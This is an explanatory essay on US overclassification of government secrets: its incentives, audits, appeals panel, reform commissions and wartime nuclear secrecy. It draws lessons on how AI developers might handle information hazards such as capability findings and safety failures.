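# Lessons from overclassification for managing AI information hazards

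## Classified information and information hazards

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted to people it has cleared, with penalties for disclosure. Governments classify war plans, the names of spies, weapon designs and weaknesses in their own systems. Overclassification means classifying information that does not need to be secret, or classifying information at too high a level or for too long. US officials and scholars have complained about it for decades. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), introduced the broader term "information hazard" for any risk that arises from spreading true information, whether or not a government is involved.

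Companies that build AI models now learn things that others could use to do harm. For example, they might learn that a model can find flaws in widely used software, or that a certain kind of request defeats its safeguards. The companies and their governments have to decide what to publish, and states have been making similar decisions about classified information for much longer.

### How classification works

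In the United States, the president sets most classification rules. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act. In *Executive Order 13526*, President Barack Obama (2009) set four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own, control or have produced the information. The information must belong to one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources, cryptology and infrastructure vulnerabilities. Finally, the official must have reason to expect that disclosure would damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

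Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause "damage," Secret if "serious damage," and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage." To read classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. Need-to-know means that the person's official work requires that particular information, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file.

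Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only the president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials with written authority can make it. Derivative classification occurs when someone quotes, summarises or paraphrases classified information in a new document and copies its marking. That person needs no special authority. If the new document draws on several classified sources, it takes the longest period of secrecy among them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) gives the last available counts, which are rough and date from 2017, as 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, so a mistake in an original decision can be repeated in many documents.

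The Pentagon may soon rely heavily on software for original classification decisions too. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) described a trial of an AI system that, if it works, will become the department's single reference for these decisions. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that automation could reduce misclassification but might also misclassify information faster.

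The written rules discourage overclassification. Under Obama's order, officials must not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, and must choose the lower level when they doubt the level. They may not use classification to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Each original classification decision must set a date or event for declassification, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption. Anyone with authorised access to information may challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel.

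But most of these checks are within the executive branch. The panel's members come from the same government that classifies the information, and the "if in doubt" rule gives nobody a right to go to court. The Yale law professor Oona Hathaway, in *Secrecy's End* (2021), found that in prosecutions under the Espionage Act, the main law against leaking, no court has examined whether a classification marking was justified.

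### Why overclassification has no agreed definition

Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 without defining overclassification. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, pointed this out in 2013, after the inspectors general who had to audit each agency had sought a definition. They got one from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system. It defined overclassification as classifying information that fails one or more of the executive order's conditions for classification. Officials have classified material such as embassy dinner menus and newspaper articles. Both would count as overclassified under this definition, the articles because the government does not own them.

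This definition is weak because the order permits officials to classify an enormous range of information and never requires them to classify any. Classifying information can meet every condition in the order and still do more harm than good. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposed a broader definition, which also includes information that officials may classify under the order but shouldn't, because secrecy obstructs some other important function or denies the public a chance to consent to a major policy. Its examples were the CIA's use of waterboarding and the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which count as overclassified only under the broader definition.

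The choice of definition changes what an audit finds. The Justice Department's inspector general applied the narrow definition and reported many marking errors but no sign of widespread misclassification. Yet in 2004 J. William Leonard, then head of the oversight office, told Congress in testimony quoted by Hathaway that a large body of information met the criteria but "really should not be classified". An auditor can apply the narrow definition by checking a document against the rules, but applying the broad one requires weighing security against other public interests. Agencies disagree about how to weigh them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, for example, describes the CIA overruling the State Department after it approved documents for release.

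### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He classified these hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads, and three of those forms matter most for secrecy.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An example in AI is the question sets that developers use to test models for dangerous abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists them as hazardous because someone else could train a model on them and so teach it those abilities.

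With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to cause harm because a capable reader can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible, as the first atomic bomb did. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Even without any of the mathematics, a skilled codebreaker who reads the announcement learns that the weaknesses exist and that work with AI can expose them.

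An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. An adversary must search among many possible ways to do harm, and a warning can shorten the search. A company that publishes which steps of making a weapon its model helps with most creates this risk even if every step is in a textbook. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, marks several items as especially likely to create information or attention hazards and recommends that a third party attest to those items.

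Secrecy works better against some of these hazards than others. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied secrecy; its members included the physicist Edward Teller. The task force concluded that classification is most worthwhile for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and that nobody had kept the truly important discoveries secret, such as that an atomic bomb can work (Defense Science Board, 1970). In Bostrom's terms, states can keep data secret for a while, but ideas get out quickly. Visible secrecy can also make an attention hazard worse, since an adversary who notices that a state is hiding something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

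Bostrom set out only to catalogue harms and did not weigh them against the benefits of openness. Calling a result an information hazard is therefore a reason to consider withholding it, but does not settle whether it should be withheld.

### What AI secrecy may cover

Arguments about secrecy in AI often run together research methods, capability findings and safety failures.

Research methods are the ways developers build, train and test models. Much of this is ordinary commercial know-how, but some is hazardous in itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) singles out methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system, rather than just testing for them, as possibly too sensitive to share.

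Capability findings are results that show what a model can do. Developers have made some of them public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. Other findings are becoming state secrets. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Withholding such findings makes the danger harder to study. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons risk breaking security laws or treaties, so they often test harmless stand-ins, such as making pharmaceuticals or growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the direct evidence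 is classified, and the size of the danger remains very uncertain.

Safety failures are cases in which a model, or the safeguards around it, did what the developer had meant to prevent. Details of these failures can help an attacker. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that a full record of a test might reveal weaknesses in safeguards and information about specific pathogens. It also describes options between full publication and secrecy. A company can redact the parts that do not bear on the result, show the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security, or require nondisclosure agreements. But failures embarrass the company that reports them, so its claim that the details are hazardous is harder to take on trust than similar claims about other information.

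One discovery can belong to more than one group. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are both evidence of what their models can do and flaws in systems that other people rely on.

### Five questions to ask of a secret

Much of the reasoning behind these questions was already present in the 1970 report.

1. Can the people keeping the secret state it narrowly? Obama's order requires officials to show which portions of a document are classified, so that one secret paragraph does not carry the other pages with it. Where the boundary is vague, cautious people withhold whatever lies near it, and the result is scope creep, the spread of a restriction beyond its intended subject. Narrowness has a real difficulty, though: harmless facts can reveal a secret when someone puts them together, and the order lets officials classify such compilations.

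2. How soon will others find it? This is the secret's rediscovery time, strictly the time that others need to find the same thing without help. The Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. Those figures also allow for spies and leaks. They were a judgement and not a measurement, and a handbook on classification in the library of the Federation of American Scientists notes that opinions differ. The board's best evidence was the hydrogen bomb, which Britain and China built without long delay despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. A short head start may still be worth having if someone uses it to repair the weakness.

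3. Who needs it to protect themselves? The Defense Science Board thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses in working systems, particularly until a remedy was ready. It added a condition: the restriction must not stop people from recognising the problem or fixing it. One way to meet that condition is managed access, which means withholding a result from the public while giving it to vetted people who need it.

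4. Who outside can check the decision? A classifying agency at least answers to a panel drawn from other departments. AI safety research has little outside checking even where nothing is secret. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Ten papers that one person coded make a small sample, but the practice is evidently not routine. Navaie proposes, among other remedies, a formal procedure for judging claims that a result is too hazardous to publish.

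5. How many people must hold it? In 2019 more than 4.2 million Americans had security clearances, and Hathaway doubts that so many people can keep secrets effectively. She contrasts them with the formula for Coca-Cola, which a private company has guarded without any classification system. Numbers also grow with use. Once the military deploys a weapon, as the Defense Science Board observed, so many people know about it that tight secrecy may stop being realistic.

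### Where companies differ from states

The Defense Science Board saw a similarity between the technical details most worth classifying and those that industry treats as proprietary, but the reasons for secrecy can differ. Bostrom lists harm to a firm's competitive position as a separate hazard from the danger that an enemy poses. A US official may not classify information to restrain competition, whereas a company may keep a result secret for that reason. Safety and competitive motives can also be hard to tell apart, because the same secret can protect both the public and the company's lead. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* describes a developer that shares test results before a release and so alerts its rivals, who then rush out their own models and spend less time on safety.

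Companies also have no general duty to declassify. An official must set an end date when classifying information, while a company can keep a finding in its files indefinitely. The difference is smaller in practice, because setting a deadline does not ensure that documents get reviewed. Lawrence reported a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages at the Pentagon.

The largest difference is that AI models can rediscover what their makers withhold. A state guards a secret by controlling people and documents. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that the two companies were restricting access to their cryptographic research. This limits who can read the research, but it cannot stop another laboratory from using a comparable model to study the same mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".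 For findings like these, even the one-year estimate of 1970 may be too long, since it assumed human researchers and spies. By contrast, no outside model can regenerate a company's internal record of how its own model misbehaved in training, so without a leak or a legal duty to disclose, the company can keep that record secret for as long as it likes.

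## How the US classification system came to keep too much

Under Obama's order, officials should leave information unclassified if they seriously doubt that it needs protection, but they have personal incentives to classify it anyway. Hathaway, who held a Top Secret clearance while working for the Pentagon's general counsel in 2014 and 2015, concluded that these incentives almost always favour classifying information and choosing a higher level over a lower one.

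### Why officials classify when in doubt

Suppose an official has written a memo and has a few seconds to decide whether to mark it Secret. If she leaves it unmarked and it gives something away, she may lose her clearance or her job, or even be prosecuted. If she marks it needlessly, probably nothing will happen to her. Obama's order provides for penalties against officials who classify improperly, but someone would first have to notice. Colleagues without access and the public can't object, because they don't know what is being withheld.

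Her choice is lopsided, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Say she sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the unmarked memo will do harm and investigators will trace it to her, and she puts the damage to her career at $100,000. Leaving the memo unmarked then costs her an expected 0.001 × $100,000 = $100, while marking it takes a minute of her time, worth $5. So she marks it, and would do the same at any risk above 1 in 20,000.

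Suppose the harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost the country $200,000 if it did, so the expected harm is $200. Keeping the memo secret costs the country $1,000 in storage, later review and losses when people who need the memo can't use it. The country would be $800 better off if she left the memo unmarked, but she pays almost none of the $1,000.

Inspections could in principle correct this. If needless marking led to a reprimand that she would pay $500 to avoid, she would stop marking the memo only when the chance of a reprimand passed 19 percent (0.19 × $500 + $5 = $100). Real inspections make a reprimand far less likely than that. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) aims to review about 1 percent of the derivatively classified documents at each agency it inspects. According to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*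 (2025), its staff inspected five agencies that year and read 161 classified documents.

The imbalance is greater when an official copies a marking from an earlier document, because copying takes almost no effort but removing the marking requires persuading whoever set it. ISOO found that most of the hundreds of classified documents one agency reported creating were email replies or forwards. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency, once complained of receiving an email marked Top Secret that wished him a merry Christmas.

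Officials who classify derivatively are also supposed to consult a classification guide, a manual in which an agency lists what to protect, at what level and for how long. ISOO examined nine guides from three agencies and found faults in eight. Three of them gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. A reader who faces the incentives above will probably choose secrecy. Another agency's guide was sound, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed knew it existed.

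Officials sometimes overclassify to conceal embarrassing facts. In 2017 the Pentagon classified counts of troops overseas that it had routinely published before. A lawsuit eventually forced their release, and Hathaway notes that they showed no cut in troop levels in Iraq until the very end of Donald Trump's first term and no full withdrawal from Syria, despite promises of both. But it can be hard to tell concealment from habit. When the Pentagon classified Major General Antonio Taguba's report on the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, a critic quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2004) blamed a "bureaucratic impulse" to classify almost by reflex.

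### What the figures can support

The usual figure of about 50 million classification decisions a year comes from counts that agencies used to send to ISOO. The table combines the last count, for 2017, with earlier totals from ISOO's *2003 Annual Report* and the National Archives.

| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 234,052 | 13,993,968 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 |
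| 2017 | 58,501 | about 49 million |

Between 2003 and 2016, agencies reported about 83 percent fewer new secrets but nearly four times as many copies of existing ones. This is consistent with markings spreading from document to document, though the figures are too rough to prove it. In its commentary on the 2017 count, the Federation of American Scientists said the Information Security Oversight Office's statistics were often questionable, and that the volume of classification cannot be used to judge whether it was justified.

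ISOO also had doubts about the count, and in September 2018 its director suspended it while his office worked out a more accurate method (Bradley, 2018, *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*). ISOO waived the old forms again for 2020, and its report for 2024 has no total for classification decisions. The figure of 50 million is therefore about nine years old, and nobody outside the government can tell whether it has since risen or fallen.

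Spending figures are also unreliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had actually fallen that much by 2023 or agencies had changed their accounting. The number of people with clearances is more reliable. Of the 4.2 million people cleared in 2019, a government report counted 1,384,060 with Top Secret clearances.

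Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the House oversight committee, said at a hearing in 2016 that 50 to 90 percent of classified material "is not properly labeled". The best-known claim about overclassification gives the same range for material that could safely be public, but Chaffetz's wording would also cover a Top Secret document that should only be Confidential. J. William Leonard, the ISOO director who told Congress in 2004 that much classified information should not be classified, put the share at over 50 percent. His estimate deserves weight because he knew the system well, but neither figure came from an audit.

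The recorded results of classification reviews depend heavily on which documents were reviewed. In 2017 government employees formally challenged hundreds of classifications, and FAS reported that 8 percent of the challenges succeeded. In 2016 agencies released 43 percent of the pages they reviewed under their main declassification programmes for historically valuable records. When members of the public requested particular records that year, agencies released 47 percent of the pages in full and another 37 percent in part. None of these groups is a random sample of what officials classify today. Records also become less sensitive with age, so releasing an old one does not show that the original decision to classify it was wrong.

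### The Moynihan and 9/11 commissions

In 1994 Congress set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, with the Republican congressman Larry Combest. Its 1997 *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described secrecy as a form of government regulation that differs from other forms because the public cannot know how much of it there is or what it covers. The commission found that, outside nuclear energy, secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret", because classification rested on executive orders and had never had a basis in statute.

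Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) quoted the commission's conclusion that "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall". The commission reasoned that people stop respecting a marking they see on trivial documents. Well before Edward Snowden's leaks, it had found that leaks were "almost routine" and that neither the public nor government employees trusted the system. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of its report, also described a "default" to classification, in which officials classify more by rote than by judgement.

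Its main proposal was a law under which officials could classify information only if they could demonstrate a need to protect it. According to a summary by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), secrecy would lapse after 10 years unless an agency certified the need again, and would end after 30 years unless the agency could show that disclosure would harm a person or a government activity. This would have changed the calculation in the example above, because keeping a secret would have taken work.

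Members of both parties introduced the proposals as the Government Secrecy Act, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but Congress never passed it. Twenty years later, a witness who had testified before the commission told Congress that most of its recommendations "never happened". The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, published the statement on its blog, Unredacted. The commission did get part of what it wanted. The National Archives now has a National Declassification Center, and Obama's order includes a 10-year default.

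The 9/11 Commission found similar incentives between agencies. Its 2004 report said that officials who shared information risked criminal, civil and administrative penalties and could expect little reward, while nobody faced consequences for the long-term harm of overclassification. According to Courthouse News, the commission determined that agencies had contributed to the attacks by hoarding intelligence. It recommended more sharing.

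The best-known case involves two of the September 11 hijackers. By March 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not get them onto the government's watchlist until August 2001, and the FBI started looking for them too late. Secrecy was only one cause. Some officials misunderstood the legal limits on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators, and others failed to pass on what they knew. Still, the investigators who didn't get the information worked for the government, had clearances, and were responsible for catching terrorists.

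Even Congress had trouble publishing what it learned about the attacks. A *Washington Post* editorial quoted by the Congressional Research Service described more than six months of "wrangling" before a joint congressional inquiry got approval to publish its report.

### Automatic declassification

In principle, automatic declassification at 25 years means no one has to decide that a secret has expired, but agencies may exempt nine categories of information (ISOO, 2026). An interagency panel must approve each agency's exemptions, some of which can extend secrecy past 50 or even 75 years.

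In practice, someone usually has to read the records for exempt material before they are declassified. If a record contains another agency's information, the reviewer may have to refer it to that agency for its own review. One document can wait for several agencies in turn. In 2024 the government had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working mainly on declassification, only 390 of them on automatic declassification.

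Some recent changes should shorten the queue for old records. A waiver that took effect in June 2026 lets agencies release most State Department information dated 2006 or earlier without sending it back to the department (ISOO, 2026). The State Department has also used AI to help review its diplomatic cables, because there are too many for people to read, and had processed 450,000 this way by June 2024. Neither change affects the incentive to classify new records.

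### The appeals panel

Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified record through a procedure called mandatory declassification review. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Bill Clinton created in 1995. A requester can also go to the panel if the agency takes more than a year to decide the request or more than 180 days to decide the internal appeal. Three departments (Justice, State and Defense) each have a member on the panel, as do the National Security Council, the National Archives and the intelligence director's office. A CIA member joins them when the case involves CIA information. The panel decides by majority vote, so it can overrule an agency that wants to keep a record secret. The agency's head then has 60 days to appeal to the president.

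Agencies often lose declassification appeals. The table draws on the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) and, for 2024, on the Information Security Oversight Office.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
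| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

Over the panel's first 23 years, officials from other departments reviewed documents that an agency wanted to keep secret and released at least part of three in four. The rate varied considerably from year to year. In 2017 the panel upheld the agency on only 7 percent of documents, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). The documents are not typical, because requesters choose them and a few experienced researchers file many of the appeals. Three researchers received decisions on 412 documents between 2015 and 2019.

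The panel's main weakness is that it decides too few appeals. It had 221 waiting in 2010 and has more than 1,200 now. In 2024 it decided 14 and closed another 44 for administrative reasons, while 34 new ones arrived. If appeals keep closing and arriving at that pace, the panel will need about 50 years to clear the queue. One of the appeals it decided that year dated from 2014 and concerned documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961, which the panel released in full.

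The panel's decisions have also had little effect beyond the documents under appeal. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praised the panel's fairness but found no appreciable change in how some agencies classify. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) compared the panel to an appeals court whose rulings the lower courts ignore, because agencies did not adopt its decisions as guidance and the panel published no real opinions explaining them. Requesters therefore had to fight over the same kind of information repeatedly.

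In August 2026 ISOO tried to fix both problems by requiring agencies to treat the panel's decisions as precedents and rewrite their classification guides to match (ISOO, 2026). ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, promised in its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that staff would check that agencies had done so. If agencies comply, a single ruling could change how officials mark thousands of later documents.

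The plan for the backlog looks weaker. More than half of the pending appeals reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. The panel can now send those cases back to the agency, which gets another year, or another 180 days for an internal appeal, plus 30 days for notification. Staff will track the new deadlines, but the rules set no penalty for missing them.

### Why reform stalls

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 relied on audits by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, who were required to examine classification twice. A summary by their council, CIGIE (2019), covers the work of 13 of them. At the Justice Department, auditors sampled 141 documents in 2013 and found 357 marking errors. Many were in the fields that record who classified a document and which source the marking came from. An auditor can find such errors without judging whether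 the contents need to be secret.

The audits changed behaviour at the department. Its original classification decisions fell from 4,455 in 2013 to zero in 2015, as FAS (2016) reported, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General credited better training, updated guides and fewer people with the authority to classify. It also credited more precise reporting, so part of the fall may come from how decisions were counted. Derivative decisions, which copy existing markings into new documents, fell much less, from 8.4 million in 2012 to 7.7 million in 2015.

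A few other measures have addressed the problem closer to its source. A government-wide review that ISOO reported in 2018 led agencies to cancel 221 of their 2,865 classification guides, so officials could no longer cite them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, began to require officials to justify each original classification decision in writing, describe the damage that disclosure would do, and write an unclassified paraphrase. FAS reported that ISOO considered this approach a best practice. It makes classifying more work for the person who does it, which few other reforms have done.

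Larger changes have mostly failed, partly because the agencies that would have to change also run the system. They write the guides, answer the first requests for review and hold most of the seats on the appeals panel. In its report on 2017, ISOO recommended adding a member of the public to that panel, but every member it listed for 2024 was still an official. The National Security Council's staff began overhauling the classification rules in June 2022. ISOO reported that by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, the process had identified some important improvements but produced no new policies.

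Congress could write the classification rules into law, as Moynihan's commission wanted, but for decades it has mostly left them to presidents. Hathaway thinks past reforms failed partly because reformers assumed that more openness means less security, and so asked for little. She proposes far more automatic declassification, fewer criminal penalties for disclosure, and different incentives for the people who apply classification markings.

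### Schoenfeld's dissent

The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld thinks that critics of government secrecy overstate the problem. In his book *Necessary Secrets* (2010), he argued that a democracy needs both secrecy and openness to govern, and that newspapers had done real damage by publishing counterterrorism secrets, as the *New York Times* did in 2005 when it reported on warrantless wiretapping. He thinks overclassification does not entitle leakers and editors to decide for themselves which secrets to reveal.

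Some evidence supports a milder view of overclassification. The well-known percentages for how much is overclassified are impressions. beSpacific's *Follow-up Audit* quotes Justice Department auditors who saw no signs of "widespread misclassification". Agencies rejected about 92 percent of the classification challenges their own employees brought in 2017. The appeals panel's record mostly concerns old documents that somebody already suspected were harmless.

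The critics have good answers to most of this. The auditors used the narrow definition of overclassification, which doesn't cover the kind of document Leonard complained about. Employees' challenges go first to the agency that classified the information, so a low success rate is weak evidence that the classifications were right. Leonard and Hayden also had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since both had helped run the system they criticised.

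Schoenfeld is right that nobody has shown what share of classified information could safely be public, but the case for reform does not depend on a particular percentage. If Moynihan's commission was right that excess secrecy makes people careless with real secrets, then anyone who wants to protect those secrets has a reason to support reducing unnecessary classification.

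## Nuclear secrets, from withheld papers to "born secret" law

In April 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, physicists at Columbia University, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their result showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the same group, asked them not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually took Szilard's side and Fermi kept quiet.

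German physicists made their own measurement the following January and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, but they never had enough of it and never built a working reactor. Weart thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, also thinks it might have changed the German programme significantly.

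### How much the silence mattered

More recent work suggests that it mattered less. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the results in the German reports. Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area, its absorption cross section, and a good moderator has a small one. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how far neutrons travelled through a ball of Siemens graphite and worked out a cross section of 9.2 millibarns. To find out how much of this came from impurities, they burned some of the graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7 millibarns. That left 7.5 for the carbon itself, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that a chain reaction could not work above 7.8.

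Bothe and Jensen had missed the boron, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. Some boron escapes as gas when graphite burns, so the ash contained too little of it. Fermi burned American graphite within two weeks of their experiment and was just as puzzled by the result. Both countries also used a value for carbon's neutron scattering that was about a fifth too low, which made their absorption figures too high. The table shows the wartime values, in millibarns, and the corrections by Park and colleagues.

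| Graphite | Wartime value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens (Germany, 1941) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX (United States, 1942) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer (United States, 1942) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT (United States, 1942) | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The figure for pure carbon is about 3.2, so the Germans were right only about the graphite they had, not about carbon itself. Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in that graphite in April 1941. The German army knew about it when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and concluded that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. The Americans managed it because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could give their graphite order the highest priority in war production. Germany did not have enough coke even for its steel.

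If Fermi had published his figure of 3.0, Bothe would probably have suspected impurities straight away. That might have saved the Germans the three months before Hanle's discovery, but it would not have given them better coke. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but the Americans wanted about 250 tons for their first large experiment.

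Keeping quiet was still a good decision, because Szilard could not have known how short of materials Germany would be, and Fermi lost only an early publication. But the secrecy may have hurt America's friends. French physicists who fled to England had committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the carbon paper could have changed their approach too.

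### Why the first pact failed

Szilard had tried to arrange broader secrecy a year earlier. In March 1939 his group and a team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot independently found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but ask the editors not to print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

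Joliot refused, and his laboratory's refusal alone was enough to sink the pact. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues strongly doubted that everyone would keep to such an agreement. They also needed credit for discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. A press release had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced their result, so secrecy looked pointless as well as risky. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about the possibilities.

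The second attempt worked better, partly because of the war and partly because of its design. In June 1940, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission so that his committee could review them before publication. The committee passed harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. The journals would eventually publish the sensitive papers with their original dates. Breit had few editors to persuade because nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, the *Physical Review*. The government took no part. When Szilard asked its uranium committee for help that April, an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

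The review came slightly too late to stop one result from being published. Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process without seeing its connection to fission.

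### What the Soviet Union learned anyway

The missing papers were themselves a clue to the secret work. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Soviet forces, noticed in 1942 that foreign scientific journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

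Flerov's letter may not have had much effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet spies had already reported the British and American effort soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the Soviet project, both the scientists and the intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Still, the gap in the journals was enough for one capable reader to work out the most important fact without help from spies.

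Spies then supplied much of the detail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico, passed information to the Soviet Union during and after the war. David Greenglass, a machinist also at Los Alamos, testified in 1951 that he had passed on details of the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The army had meanwhile kept the project secret from most of the American government. Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, notes that Harry Truman did not learn its purpose until he became president in April 1945. The army also held the project's own workers to a strict need-to-know rule. Quist reports that this rule caused a significant delay at least once and allegedly nearly led to an accidental chain reaction at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. So the secrecy failed against a determined foreign state while keeping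 information from people who had good reasons to want it.

### Born secret

After the war, Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of what became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 tried to leave basic science free and restrict only the related technical information. Legislators struggled to separate the two, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. The final Act restricted both basic science and the related technical information.

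The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category, Restricted Data, for "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and its use to generate power. The 1954 Act, which is still in force, kept nearly the same scope and added weapon design. Under either definition, almost any fact about nuclear energy is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it.

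Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data does not have to be classified by an official or have any connection to the government. A fact that fits the definition is restricted from the moment someone first thinks of it, a doctrine known as "born secret" or "born classified". Someone could work out a weapon design at home without breaking the Act and still have no right to keep the notes. The Act forbids them from sharing the design with people without clearance if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

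The government later explained, in a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, that Congress wanted to make sure nobody released a sensitive discovery before the government could assess it. This is a serious argument, because publication can't be undone, while a mistaken delay usually can. But the rule puts the burden on researchers, who must guess what a secret category contains.

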